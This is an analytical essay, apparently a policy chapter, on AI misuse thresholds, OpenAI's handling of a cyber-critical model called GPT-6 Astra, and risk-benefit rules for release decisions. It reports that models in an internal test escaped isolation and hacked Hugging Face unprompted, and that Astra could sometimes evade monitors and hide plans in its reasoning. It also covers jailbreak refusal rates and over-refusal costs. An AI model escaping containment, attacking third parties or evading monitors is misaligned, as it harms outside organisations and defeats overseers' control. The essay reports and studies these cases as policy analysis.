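The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must still judge what counts as "significant", and suggests that the industry agree on a meaning. A developer could also set a number for the necessary uplift before testing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) takes this approach. It sets out how to calculate whether uplift exceeds a threshold, then applies the method to a pre-release model in a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, with 527 usable "red teams". The developer should derive this number from a limit on risk, so that it isn't just an arbitrary replacement for "significant".

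The 2025 decisions depended more on the burden of proof than on the definitions of "significantly" or "meaningful." Anthropic and OpenAI treated uncertainty about whether a model had crossed the threshold as a reason to act, so they didn't have to settle the definition. This was practical at the lower threshold, which required added filters and security. At OpenAI's Critical threshold, the same rule would mean halting development whenever the company couldn't rule out that a model would help an expert create a novel agent. OpenAI would then have a strong commercial reason to demand clearer evidence before treating the threshold as crossed, so it should say in advance whether "cannot rule out" will be enough at that threshold.

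## Thresholds for cyberattacks

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that threshold years before any model came near it. Within a month it decided that Astra had crossed the threshold and released the model anyway, with stronger safeguards. Whether the release was reasonable depends partly on how cyberattacks differ from biological attacks.

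### How the threat differs from biological weapons

Criminals attack companies every day, so developers can use past attacks to estimate risk. Murray and colleagues could estimate 2,000 attempts a year for one narrow kind of ransomware attack, and Anterola and colleagues could start from a rough figure for annual global cybercrime losses. A developer can therefore state a cyber limit as an expected loss and find out later if its estimate was badly wrong. If ransomware losses rose from $200 million to $640 million in the year after a release, as in the invented example, insurers and police would notice, although they might struggle to say how much of the rise one model had caused. Biological attacks are so rare that even a sixfold rise in their probability, as in the invented example, could go unnoticed for decades.

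Frequent attacks also give a developer a chance to correct its mistakes. AI Lab Watch argued in 2025 that cyber and biological misuse were relatively low-stakes for models that a company runs on its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is fairly persuasive for ransomware, but much less so for a biological attack, where the first success could be catastrophic, or for an attack on a power grid.

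The other big difference is that defenders need the same skill as attackers. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it, and a defender often has to show that an attack would work before a busy software team treats the flaw as urgent. After Astra broke into a browser and an operating system in OpenAI's tests, OpenAI asked it to write reports and patches for the flaws it had found, and sent the findings to the software's maintainers. Biology has nearly the same overlap between harmful and useful knowledge, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a patch. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a possibly brief period in which AI could give defenders an advantage. That advantage depends on organisations installing the patches, and ransomware groups make much of their money from organisations that don't install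 them.

Google applies this difference when it decides how well to protect a model's weights. It recommends the same level of security for models that reach its critical levels for cyber and for weapons, but for different reasons. Defences against some weapons are hard to build, so a leak could be very damaging, but the people whom a model could most help with weapons are unlikely to be able to steal it. Well-resourced states might well try to steal a model that is good at hacking, but Google thinks automated defence and social adaptation would limit the damage enough that costlier security isn't warranted. That seems optimistic about how quickly hospitals and small firms could adapt.

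A model that is good at hacking can also threaten its own developer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models in an internal hacking test with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. A cyber threshold therefore has to apply before release, even though this incident was not misuse. OpenAI requires safeguards against a model's own unauthorised actions before large-scale internal use at its High level for cyber, but not at its High level for biology.

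### Who has a formal threshold

| Threshold | What crosses it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | Strong security, and safeguards before release and large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: Critical | Attacking many well-protected critical systems through unknown flaws, or planning and carrying out novel attacks, without human help | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
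| Google: critical level | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Safeguards, a safety case and stronger security |
| Meta | "Substantially contribute" to a cyberattack scenario | Reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before release |
| Anthropic | Apparently no formal threshold | Decided case by case |

OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, so testers can check them fairly directly, but they don't show how much harm OpenAI would accept. Google's threshold refers to harm, so to apply it Google has to estimate how many attacks the model would add and how much damage they would do. Google doesn't say how large "severe scale" is. It has a lower, "tracked" level for weapons but not for cyberattacks, so a model that caused significant but not severe losses would not reach any of its cyber thresholds. But Google's cyber threshold doesn't specify an actor,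 so a model that helped only states would count, whereas its weapons threshold covers only actors with low to medium resources.

AI Lab Watch worried that OpenAI's High threshold requires a model to automate attacks, when a model could make human hackers far more effective before it automated anything. In a hypothetical example, a model adds $440 million a year to ransomware losses while criminals still run every attack. OpenAI's wording probably covers such a model, because it mentions automation as one way of removing bottlenecks. But the company could reasonably interpret the wording either way, and that ambiguity is a problem in a threshold.

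Meta's scenarios are better suited to ordinary cybercrime than OpenAI's focus on technical skill, because they include large-scale scams, which may require no hacking.

Anthropic has misuse thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. It still restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of cyber risk, and that restriction was at least as cautious as anything OpenAI's thresholds required at the time. But without a threshold, outsiders can't tell what would lead Anthropic to restrict its next model, and they have no earlier promise to hold it to if it doesn't.

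### From "cannot rule out" to release

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in two ways. The first is to find and develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels, without human help, for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and a hardened system is one its owner has deliberately made difficult to attack. The second is to devise "novel strategies for cyberattacks" and carry them out from start to finish on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

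On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the weights. Work that already met them continued. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra in which the model could take actions, including during training.

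On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the company's newest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as were a significant number of smaller jobs. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, so the Critical threshold does not explain all of the slowdown. OpenAI said the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework that contains the threshold.

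OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

### Whether Astra met the definition

OpenAI and Irregular, an outside security company, compared Astra with OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

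| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how compiled programs function, with four tries each | 99.2% solved | 68.7% solved |
| Breaking through software of the kind OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Irregular: finding and using flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Irregular: long, multi-stage attacks, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

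Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of a browser that runs web pages' code. The score is limited evidence of skill because Astra may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded by using a different published flaw that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

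The most relevant tests were against a current browser and an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and some standard tools, then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Astra broke out of the browser's protections in 29 hours, but the experts then found that the tested browser lacked some of the public version's defences. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control within 12 hours.

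These results clearly satisfy parts of the first condition, since the flaws were new, the attacks worked, and no human guided the research. "Many" and "critical" are harder to establish. OpenAI described only two such expert tests, and neither target was a power grid's control system or a bank's payment network. Irregular's tests add some breadth, because Astra's successes included new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. It is unclear why OpenAI's experts and Irregular got different results on hardened targets. They may have meant different things by "hardened", or Irregular may have given the model less time.

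The evidence for the second condition was weaker in September. Irregular's multi-stage attacks come closest to testing it. Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts at them, but a high score on prepared scenarios doesn't establish that the strategies were novel.

On the published evidence, then, the model only partly met the literal definition. OpenAI was still right to treat the definition as met. A model that can break into a major browser in under two days might well succeed against many other systems on which nobody has tested it, and waiting for proof that it could break into "many" systems would have delayed the safeguards.

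OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) originally required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects" to meet the first condition for Critical. Read literally, a single program that the model couldn't exploit would have kept it below Critical, so Irregular's seven unsolved challenges would have been more than enough. In April 2025, OpenAI changed "all software projects" to "many hardened real-world critical systems". This made the threshold stricter, since a model could now reach Critical without exploiting every project, although companies are often criticised for rewriting their thresholds.

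### The safeguards at release

OpenAI planned for the possibility that people would misuse Astra and that Astra would attack something on its own initiative. Its worst misuse scenarios were an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars.

Astra refused 91.5% of OpenAI's test attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. That is a large improvement, but if refusals were the only safeguard, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses automated monitors to check conversations and block dangerous answers, gives accounts that look risky a more restrictive version of the model, and limits the most advanced cyber help to vetted users.

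OpenAI found new ways past the safeguards and says it addressed them. Four outside companies also attacked the safeguards and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. This testing is better evidence than the refusal rate because the testers could see which layer had blocked them and adapt. But OpenAI published only a summary of its internal safeguards report and gave no estimate of the remaining risk, so outsiders can't compare that risk with a limit.

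Monitoring also became less dependable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to. This matters most for the risk of the model acting on its own, because the monitors for that risk rely partly on reading its reasoning.

### The British tests

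In December, the UK government's AI Security Institute published stronger evidence on the second condition. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. In most such tests, the designers plant a route in for the model to find, but Zero Energy had no planted route, and its design had gone through a security review. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts spent five months building the network with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

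GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, which implies with 95% confidence that its true success rate on this network is at least 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) quotes the institute as having expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

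Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out three conditions that made the models' task easier:

- The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- No security team was watching the network or responding to the attack.
- An error in the setup gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended.

The lack of defenders may have made a big difference. In one of Irregular's sets of short tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at avoiding detection, so an alert security team might have stopped some runs. Because of the setup error, we also can't tell from the test how often the models would have succeeded from the intended starting point. But many companies have nobody watching their networks at night, and criminals often begin with a stolen password.

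GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, and its median cost was $168. In the invented ransomware example, criminals who have the model make 4,000 attempts a year. At $168 each, the attempts would cost $672,000, about 0.1% of the $640 million in losses they cause. Cost would therefore hardly limit the number of attacks, and a risk estimate that assumed otherwise would be too low.

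The institute thinks the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The results fit the second condition well, since the models got through a well-designed network without help. Customers get the public versions with the safeguards on, so the results don't measure the risk from those versions. They show how much depends on the safeguards, and on keeping the weights away from thieves who could remove them. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now. This is sensible, because other developers will probably build equally capable models, and some may release the weights.

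### Did the line hold?

One view is that OpenAI handled the case properly. It described a dangerous ability in 2023, watched for it, and told the public within a day of concluding that a model might have it. It then delayed some training, spent heavily on monitoring, and limited access to the most dangerous features. A capability threshold, unlike a red line, allows release once the safeguards are good enough. A developer that treated every capability threshold as a ban would also deprive defenders of tools they need to prepare for models from less careful competitors.

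The opposite view is that the threshold stopped constraining OpenAI as soon as a valuable product reached it. "Critical" was OpenAI's highest level and the only one at which its framework mentioned halting development. Many readers would have expected OpenAI to hold back a model at that level for a long time. Instead, in under a month, OpenAI itself decided that the model had crossed the threshold, that the safeguards were sufficient and that it could release the model.

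The framework never promised to withhold a Critical model. It made two main demands, and included one expectation:

| What the April 2025 framework contained | What happened |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI paused some work and continued the rest under stricter controls |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, during development as well as before release | OpenAI judged that it had done so |
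| "We expect" to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | OpenAI was still rewriting it in August, and released Astra under the 2025 definition |

The halt is the most doubtful. OpenAI could plausibly argue that its stricter controls were the specified safeguards, so any work that met them could continue. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a Critical standard, so outsiders can't check whether one existed when the work continued. It was still developing its approach after the release. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls full safety cases for training runs an "aspirational north star". The commitment to halt would also be hard to enforce, because it belongs to OpenAI's voluntary framework. The document OpenAI wrote for regulators repeats the Critical definition almost word for word but omits the halt.

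The second demand is so loosely worded that OpenAI could hardly fail to meet it. AI Lab Watch complained in 2025 that "sufficiently minimize" would describe adequate safeguards at any level of danger, and that OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. The 2023 framework was more specific. It allowed release only if safeguards brought a model's risk score down to "medium", which for cyberattacks meant roughly doubling a skilled attacker's productivity. But OpenAI planned to measure this by rerunning the same tests with the safeguards on, and AI Lab Watch rightly pointed out that safeguards can pass such a test and still fail against someone trying to bypass them.

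On the public record, OpenAI probably followed the letter of its framework, though there is some doubt about the halt. The threshold worked well as an alarm but poorly as a limit, because OpenAI had not decided beforehand how good the safeguards had to be and had to settle this with a finished model waiting for release. A developer can avoid this problem by setting the required safeguard performance along with the threshold. In the invented ransomware example, the safeguards have to stop 89% of the added losses, and the developer can publish that figure and the tests it will use before it starts training the model.

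## Weighing a model's benefits against its misuse risk

A developer can usually release a model to everyone, to vetted customers only, or as a download. These options differ in how much good they do and how much misuse they allow. A risk limit can rule out some options, but the developer also has to compare benefits to choose among the rest. The decision can change depending on whether the developer compares benefits before or after applying the limit.

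### What counts as a benefit

Defensive use is the benefit most closely tied to misuse, since it can prevent some of the same kinds of losses that misuse causes. Research can help in a similar way, as a model that can troubleshoot a virologist's experiment might speed up vaccine development. Most use is more ordinary, such as drafting letters or writing software, where each instance is worth little but there are a great many of them.

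Developers also learn from releasing a model. Users run into failures that testers missed, and attempts at misuse show whether the risk estimate was accurate. In its second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that developers consider deploying models in ways that provide such evidence without significant misuse risk. Without the condition about risk, a developer could justify almost any release as an experiment. Developers also gain this benefit only if they compare their predictions with what happened.

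Revenue is a poor measure of a model's benefits because it leaves out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, and it includes subscriptions paid by criminals. For example, a hospital that pays $1 million for a security service and avoids $5 million in losses has gained $4 million, which doesn't appear in the developer's accounts.

### Counting only what the model adds

Developers should measure a model's benefits against the same baseline as its harms. Suppose defenders could prevent $500 million of losses a year with a new model, but could prevent $200 million with the tools they already have. The model's benefit is $300 million a year. A developer that counts the full $500 million, but only the harm the model adds, overstates the case for release.

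The competitor argument also applies to both sides. If a model adds little harm because criminals could use a rival's model instead, defenders could probably use the rival's model too, so the first model also adds less benefit. The harm and the benefit may not shrink equally, since a hospital may have good reasons to avoid a supplier that a criminal would use. But a developer that cites competitors only when estimating harm leaves out their effect on the benefit.

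Holding a model back often delays its benefits rather than eliminating them. If a model would avert $300 million in damage a year, a six-month delay costs about $150 million. Assessors should also count defensive use only once. They can treat it as a benefit or subtract it from the added harm, but doing both counts the same prevented attack twice.

Developers measure benefits much less carefully than harms. Anthropic, for example, sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damages when deciding which threats to study, but its first Risk Report, from February 2026, discusses benefits for about four pages without a comparable estimate. The report includes results from BioMysteryBench, a test of useful biological data analysis, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.615 against a human baseline of 0.573. Anthropic used the result as evidence about the risk of novel weapons, but it could equally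 have used it to start estimating how much the model helps biologists.

The imbalance is understandable. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments but requires nothing equivalent for benefits. Benefits are also spread over thousands of uses, whereas a threat profile describes a single use. Hardly anyone outside a company has a reason to dispute its claim that a product is useful.

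Still, a developer can estimate a benefit by multiplying factors, as it does for harm. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 organisations use a model to check their own systems, this lowers each one's chance of a serious breach by 1.5 percentage points a year, and a breach costs $2 million. The model would then prevent 150 breaches and $300 million in losses a year. This estimate is more useful than saying that the model "helps defenders" because others can challenge each factor.

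### Two decision rules

Under the net-benefit rule, the developer picks the option with the largest benefit minus harm, with no separate limit on risk. Under the limit-first rule, the developer first discards every option above the risk limit, then compares the benefits of the rest.

The table applies both rules to the invented ransomware case, where the limit is $50 million a year in added losses and the model would add $440 million without safeguards. The averted losses come from all kinds of cyberattack, so they can exceed the $200 million that ransomware cost before the model existed.

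| Option (invented, $ millions a year) | Losses averted | Losses added | Averted minus added | Within the limit of 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release, safeguards stop 90% of added harm | 300 | 44 | 256 | Yes |
| General release, safeguards stop 80% | 300 | 88 | 212 | No |
| Vetted defenders only | 180 | 4.4 | 175.6 | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | 350 | 440 | −90 | No |

If the developer can build safeguards that stop 90% of the added harm, both rules lead to general release. Neither rule allows downloadable weights, which would help defenders more than any other release option would, but would help criminals even more.

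The rules give different results if the best available safeguards stop only 80%. The net-benefit rule still selects general release, at $212 million. The limit-first rule excludes it, because $88 million is over the limit, and selects vetted access, at $175.6 million.

If the estimates are right, the limit-first choice leaves society $36.4 million a year worse off, because vetted access prevents $83.6 million in added losses but gives up $120 million in averted ones. Economists object to fixed limits for this reason, and the objection is strong for a threat like ransomware. A limit can also treat models with similar risks very differently, since a model that adds $51 million in losses fails however useful it is, while one that adds $49 million can pass with very modest benefits.

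But the estimates may well be wrong. If organisations install only half as many patches as the developer expected, and averted losses halve, general release with 80% safeguards nets $62 million and vetted access nets $85.6 million. Vetted access is then the better choice under the net-benefit rule too.

The limit-first rule is more sensitive to errors in estimating harm. At 90%, added losses are only $6 million below the limit, so an underestimate of 15% would put the option over it. A developer that leaves a threefold safety margin would accept an estimate of at most about $17 million, which rules out general release even with the better safeguards. The developer would then give up $80.4 million a year in estimated net benefit to guard against its own errors.

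### Who gains, who loses and what cannot be undone

A net total doesn't show who gains and who loses. Large companies with security teams might get most of the $300 million, while the $88 million in losses falls on clinics and small firms that are slow to install patches. Economists often defend such sums on the grounds that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but in this case the losers are unlikely to be compensated.

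One response is to give the victims' losses more weight. If each dollar of added loss counts as $1.50, general release with 80% safeguards nets $168 million and vetted access nets $173.4 million, so vetted access becomes the better choice. But people will disagree about the weight. A limit on losses is cruder but easier to apply. It doesn't make the distribution fair, since the clinics could still lose $44 million, but it restricts how much loss a developer can impose on them for other people's benefit.

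The case for a limit is much stronger for catastrophes. Without safeguards, the model in the invented biological profile adds 5 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. If each attack kills exactly 1,000, that is five expected deaths a year. At the £1.65 million that HSE's guidance placed on preventing a death, the expected harm comes to about £8 million a year. A developer using the net-benefit rule would drop the model's biological safeguards if they cost more than that in running costs and lost benefits. Under the limit-first rule, the developer could not drop them, because the added probability without them is 50 times the limit.

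A defender of the net-benefit rule can answer that this undervalues the harm, because it leaves out far deadlier attacks. That is probably true, but the decision would then depend almost entirely on the probability of those attacks, which nobody can estimate well. Societies also recover from ransomware losses, but they might not recover from an engineered pandemic. When a mistake could cause permanent harm, it makes sense to give up some expected benefit to avoid it.

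The developer also has a conflict of interest, because it estimates both the benefits and the harms and usually earns more from a general release. Suppose an honest estimate of the losses averted by general release is $260 million. With 80% safeguards, that option nets $172 million, slightly less than vetted access. If the developer rounds the estimate up to $300 million, general release comes out ahead, and an outsider could hardly prove the estimate wrong. Under the limit-first rule, overestimating benefits can't justify an option that exceeds the limit. Underestimating harm can still get such an option approved, but outside testers examine harm more closely than benefits.

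In comments on NIST's second draft, the civil liberties nonprofit CDT (2025) asked developers to consult independent experts, who don't have an employee's strong interest in the outcome. CDT wanted these experts to include social scientists as well as engineers, and to help with threat profiles, tests and attempts to break safeguards. Developers need such experts at least as much for benefit estimates, which currently get almost no independent scrutiny.

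### Whether expected benefits may raise the limit

NIST's first draft combined the two rules by letting benefits influence the limit. Both of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's drafts let risk tolerance change when expected benefits increase, but neither mentions that tolerance should fall if a model turns out less useful than expected.

CDT praised the second draft for giving developers more robust guidance on weighing a model's benefits against its risks. But the draft's advice on comparing the benefits and drawbacks of safeguards mainly helps developers decide whether a filter is worth having, rather than whether the model is worth releasing.

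There is a good argument for letting a model's benefits affect its risk limit. Patients and regulators rightly accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill. Similarly, a model that helps defend hospitals might deserve more tolerance than one that writes advertisements, even if both add the same risk.

This argument becomes a problem when a developer applies it to its own model. With 80% safeguards, the developer could cite the $300 million in averted losses to raise its limit from $50 million to $90 million, and general release would then pass. If the limit rises whenever expected benefits exceed harms, it never changes a decision, and the developer is in effect using the net-benefit rule.

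Who weighs the benefits and when seem to matter more than whether benefits are considered at all. Schuett and colleagues listed weighing harms against benefits as one method for setting thresholds. This method is fair if somebody without a financial interest applies it in advance to a whole class of models. The limit should then stay fixed while developers test particular models against it. A developer that thinks an option over the limit is still worthwhile could publish its case and ask an outside body for an exception. No regulator currently has that role for AI in the United States, but publishing the case before the release would at least give critics time to respond.

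### The review of dangerous pathogen research

American biologists and officials have argued for more than a decade about a similar tradeoff in experiments that make viruses more transmissible or more deadly. Learning from these experiments which natural strains to watch for might help prevent a pandemic, but an accident or deliberate misuse might start one. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of these experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses.

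The National Institutes of Health then commissioned a long comparison of risks and benefits from Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. Although the study was well funded and not tied to a product launch, Gryphon measured harms more precisely than benefits, estimating the risk of laboratory accidents numerically but assessing the benefits only qualitatively.

A framework from the Department of Health and Human Services made funding possible again in December 2017. A panel reviews a proposed experiment against several criteria before the government pays for it. The potential benefits to society must justify the risks, there must be no safer method that is feasible and equally effective, and the laboratory must be able to do the work safely. These criteria combine the two decision rules. The first criterion compares benefits with harms, while the laboratory's competence is required however large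 the benefits are.

AI developers could usefully borrow the question about safer methods, because answering it means comparing a release with its alternatives instead of with doing nothing. The answer won't always settle the matter. In the invented case, vetted access is safer than general release but averts only 60% as much harm, so it is not "equally effective", and somebody still has to decide whether the extra benefit of general release is worth the extra risk.

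The framework's other useful feature is that researchers don't approve their own experiments. But the agency that wants the research also funds it, and the framework doesn't cover privately funded work. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years, which critics took as a sign that too few experiments reached it. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered a new pause on funding for dangerous experiments and told officials to replace the policy. After more than ten years, the government had still not settled how to weigh benefits against risks even for individual experiments in known laboratories, and a general-purpose model has far more uses to assess.

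### Anthropic's risk-benefit determination

Anthropic has gone further than most developers in promising to weigh benefits openly. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, each Risk Report must contain a "risk-benefit determination", in which Anthropic explains whether and why it believes the benefits justify the identified risks. The policy's stated aim is for the benefits of the company's models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". This is close to the net-benefit rule, but the policy doesn't specify a method, a unit, or a limit on harm above which benefits stop counting.

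The February 2026 report gave three main reasons for thinking that the world benefits from Anthropic's position among the leading developers:

- It can put extra effort into especially useful applications. For example, it gives nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists had used its tools for searching scientific literature in the previous 28 days.
- It can make safety practices cheap enough for competitors and regulators to adopt.
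- It can tell the public and policymakers what its models are able to do, with more credibility than an outsider would have.

Anthropic tried to count only what it adds beyond the rest of the industry, which is the right baseline. It also considered, as most developers do not, that building powerful models may help rivals build theirs sooner, through copying, leaked ideas or the investment that its success attracts. It did not know whether this acceleration was good or bad overall.

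But these benefits come mainly from Anthropic being a leading company, and only indirectly from a particular model. They can't show whether a model should go to everyone or only to vetted users, because Anthropic might remain a leading developer either way. The report concluded that the company's development and deployment "pass a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping it in a position to do useful things, but a company could use that argument for almost any release that keeps it competitive.

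The conclusion also depended heavily on the finding that risks were low. Anthropic acknowledged this and said its account of benefits might have to play a larger part in the decision if risks rose. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, later reviewed the part of the report on the risk from automated research and did not think the evidence adequately supported Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was very low. METR's criticism doesn't concern misuse, but it weakens the overall conclusion, which relied on all the main risks being low.

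Benefits more directly affected a decision about biological safeguards. In February, Anthropic had not extended its strongest filters to every use that might help a skilled team develop a novel weapon, and it warned that doing so could hold back life-science research. It was unsure whether any way of making this risk very low would be worthwhile for society. That worry is reasonable, and Anthropic judged the current risk low, though with "substantial uncertainty". Under the limit-first rule, a company would have had to show that the risk was within a stated limit before considering the effect on researchers. By July, the policy included a plan to extend the protections to more uses.

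According to the investment site Webull, Anthropic said in August that its models still passed the societal cost-benefit test. But Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, which it had no plans to release externally, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggested that the model might be specialised for internal work, or too capable or dangerous to release. Without a published comparison of the options, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic kept it in-house because of a risk-benefit judgement.

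The procedure also has gaps. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so a model can be released before the determination that covers it. If a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of its risks but doesn't have to analyze its benefits. Outside reviewers assess whether a report has enough information to judge the risks, how rigorous its reasoning is and how to reduce the risks further. They can dispute any key claim, presumably including one about benefits, but nobody has to check the benefits specifically. A full outside review is mandatory only if a report has significant redactions and covers models that have crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August report.

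Google DeepMind and Meta have written about benefits in more general terms. When Google DeepMind introduced its framework in May 2024, it said that stronger security can slow innovation and reduce access. It said it would weigh overall benefits against risks, but gave no method for doing so. Meta argued in its 2025 framework that considering both would let it preserve the benefits of AI while keeping risk at an appropriate level. Meta's release rule is closer to limit-first, since the company must reduce risk to "moderate or lower" whatever the model's benefits. But Meta itself judges whether a risk is "moderate", so expected benefits could still influence that judgement without outsiders noticing.

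### Giving defenders access first

In April 2026, Anthropic chose something like the vetted option in the table. It judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Anthropic hoped that defenders would fix many flaws before criminals had a comparable model.

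How much this helped depends on where the model had improved. "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?" (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. An improvement mainly in exploitation probably helps attackers more, because they must exploit the flaws they find, while defenders benefit most from finding flaws and only sometimes need a working exploit. That makes the restriction look wiser and the expected benefit smaller.

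On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to Fortune (2026), it blocks requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and in most cases a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers them instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Fable 5's companion model, Mythos 5, was much better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits and slightly better than Mythos Preview.

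For people who don't need help with security, this option is better than any in the invented table. They get the new model's ordinary abilities, while criminals who can't get round the filters gain little. But a small company's security team also gains little unless Anthropic vets it. The filters also have to be hard to bypass, because the model still has the stronger abilities.

OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra by reserving the model's most advanced cyber help for vetted users. Both companies decide who can use a dangerous ability separately from who can use the model. That also makes the benefits easier to assess, because the developer can ask what each group of users would gain from each ability.

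Vetting has its own weaknesses. In October 2024, Anthropic proposed judging applicants on their overall trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. A large bank can document both more easily than a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, although the volunteer's work may protect more people. Vetted organisations can also have dishonest employees or lose their passwords. In the invented case, vetted access lets through 1% of the harm the model would do without safeguards. Vetted access would exceed the limit if that share rose above about 11%, which leaves some room for error, but not enough to neglect the vetting.

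Starting with defenders can be worthwhile even under the net-benefit rule. Suppose the developer in the invented case has 80% safeguards now and could reach 90% in six months. If it gives only vetted defenders access until then, the first year looks like this:

| First year (invented, $ millions) | Losses averted | Losses added | Averted minus added |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release at once with 80% safeguards | 300 | 88 | 212 |
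| Vetted access for six months, then general release with 90% safeguards | 240 | 24.2 | 215.8 |

The staged release does slightly better and stays within the limit throughout. The two rules no longer conflict if the developer spends the six months improving its safeguards, but they still do if it only waits.

Developers can't stage the release of downloadable weights in this way, because publishing them is permanent. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that open models help outside researchers, allow independent oversight and spread control over AI. They still recommend that developers not publish the weights of models more capable than any existing one. A developer could keep some of the benefits by giving researchers supervised access, but that would do little to decentralise control.

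### The cost of blocking legitimate users

Every safeguard also blocks some people who meant no harm, and a comparison of benefits and risks should count this. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for an early version of the filters that Anthropic now uses against biological and chemical misuse. In automated tests, the filters reduced the share of attempts that got past the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate for ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power.

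An average of one extra refusal for every 260 or so requests can hide a much higher rate in one field. Suppose 1% of requests concern biology and all the extra refusals fall on them. Those refusals would block about 38% of biology requests, and the people who lose the most would be those whose research makes up much of the model's benefit. A developer should therefore measure refusals separately for the professions that a filter is most likely to affect.

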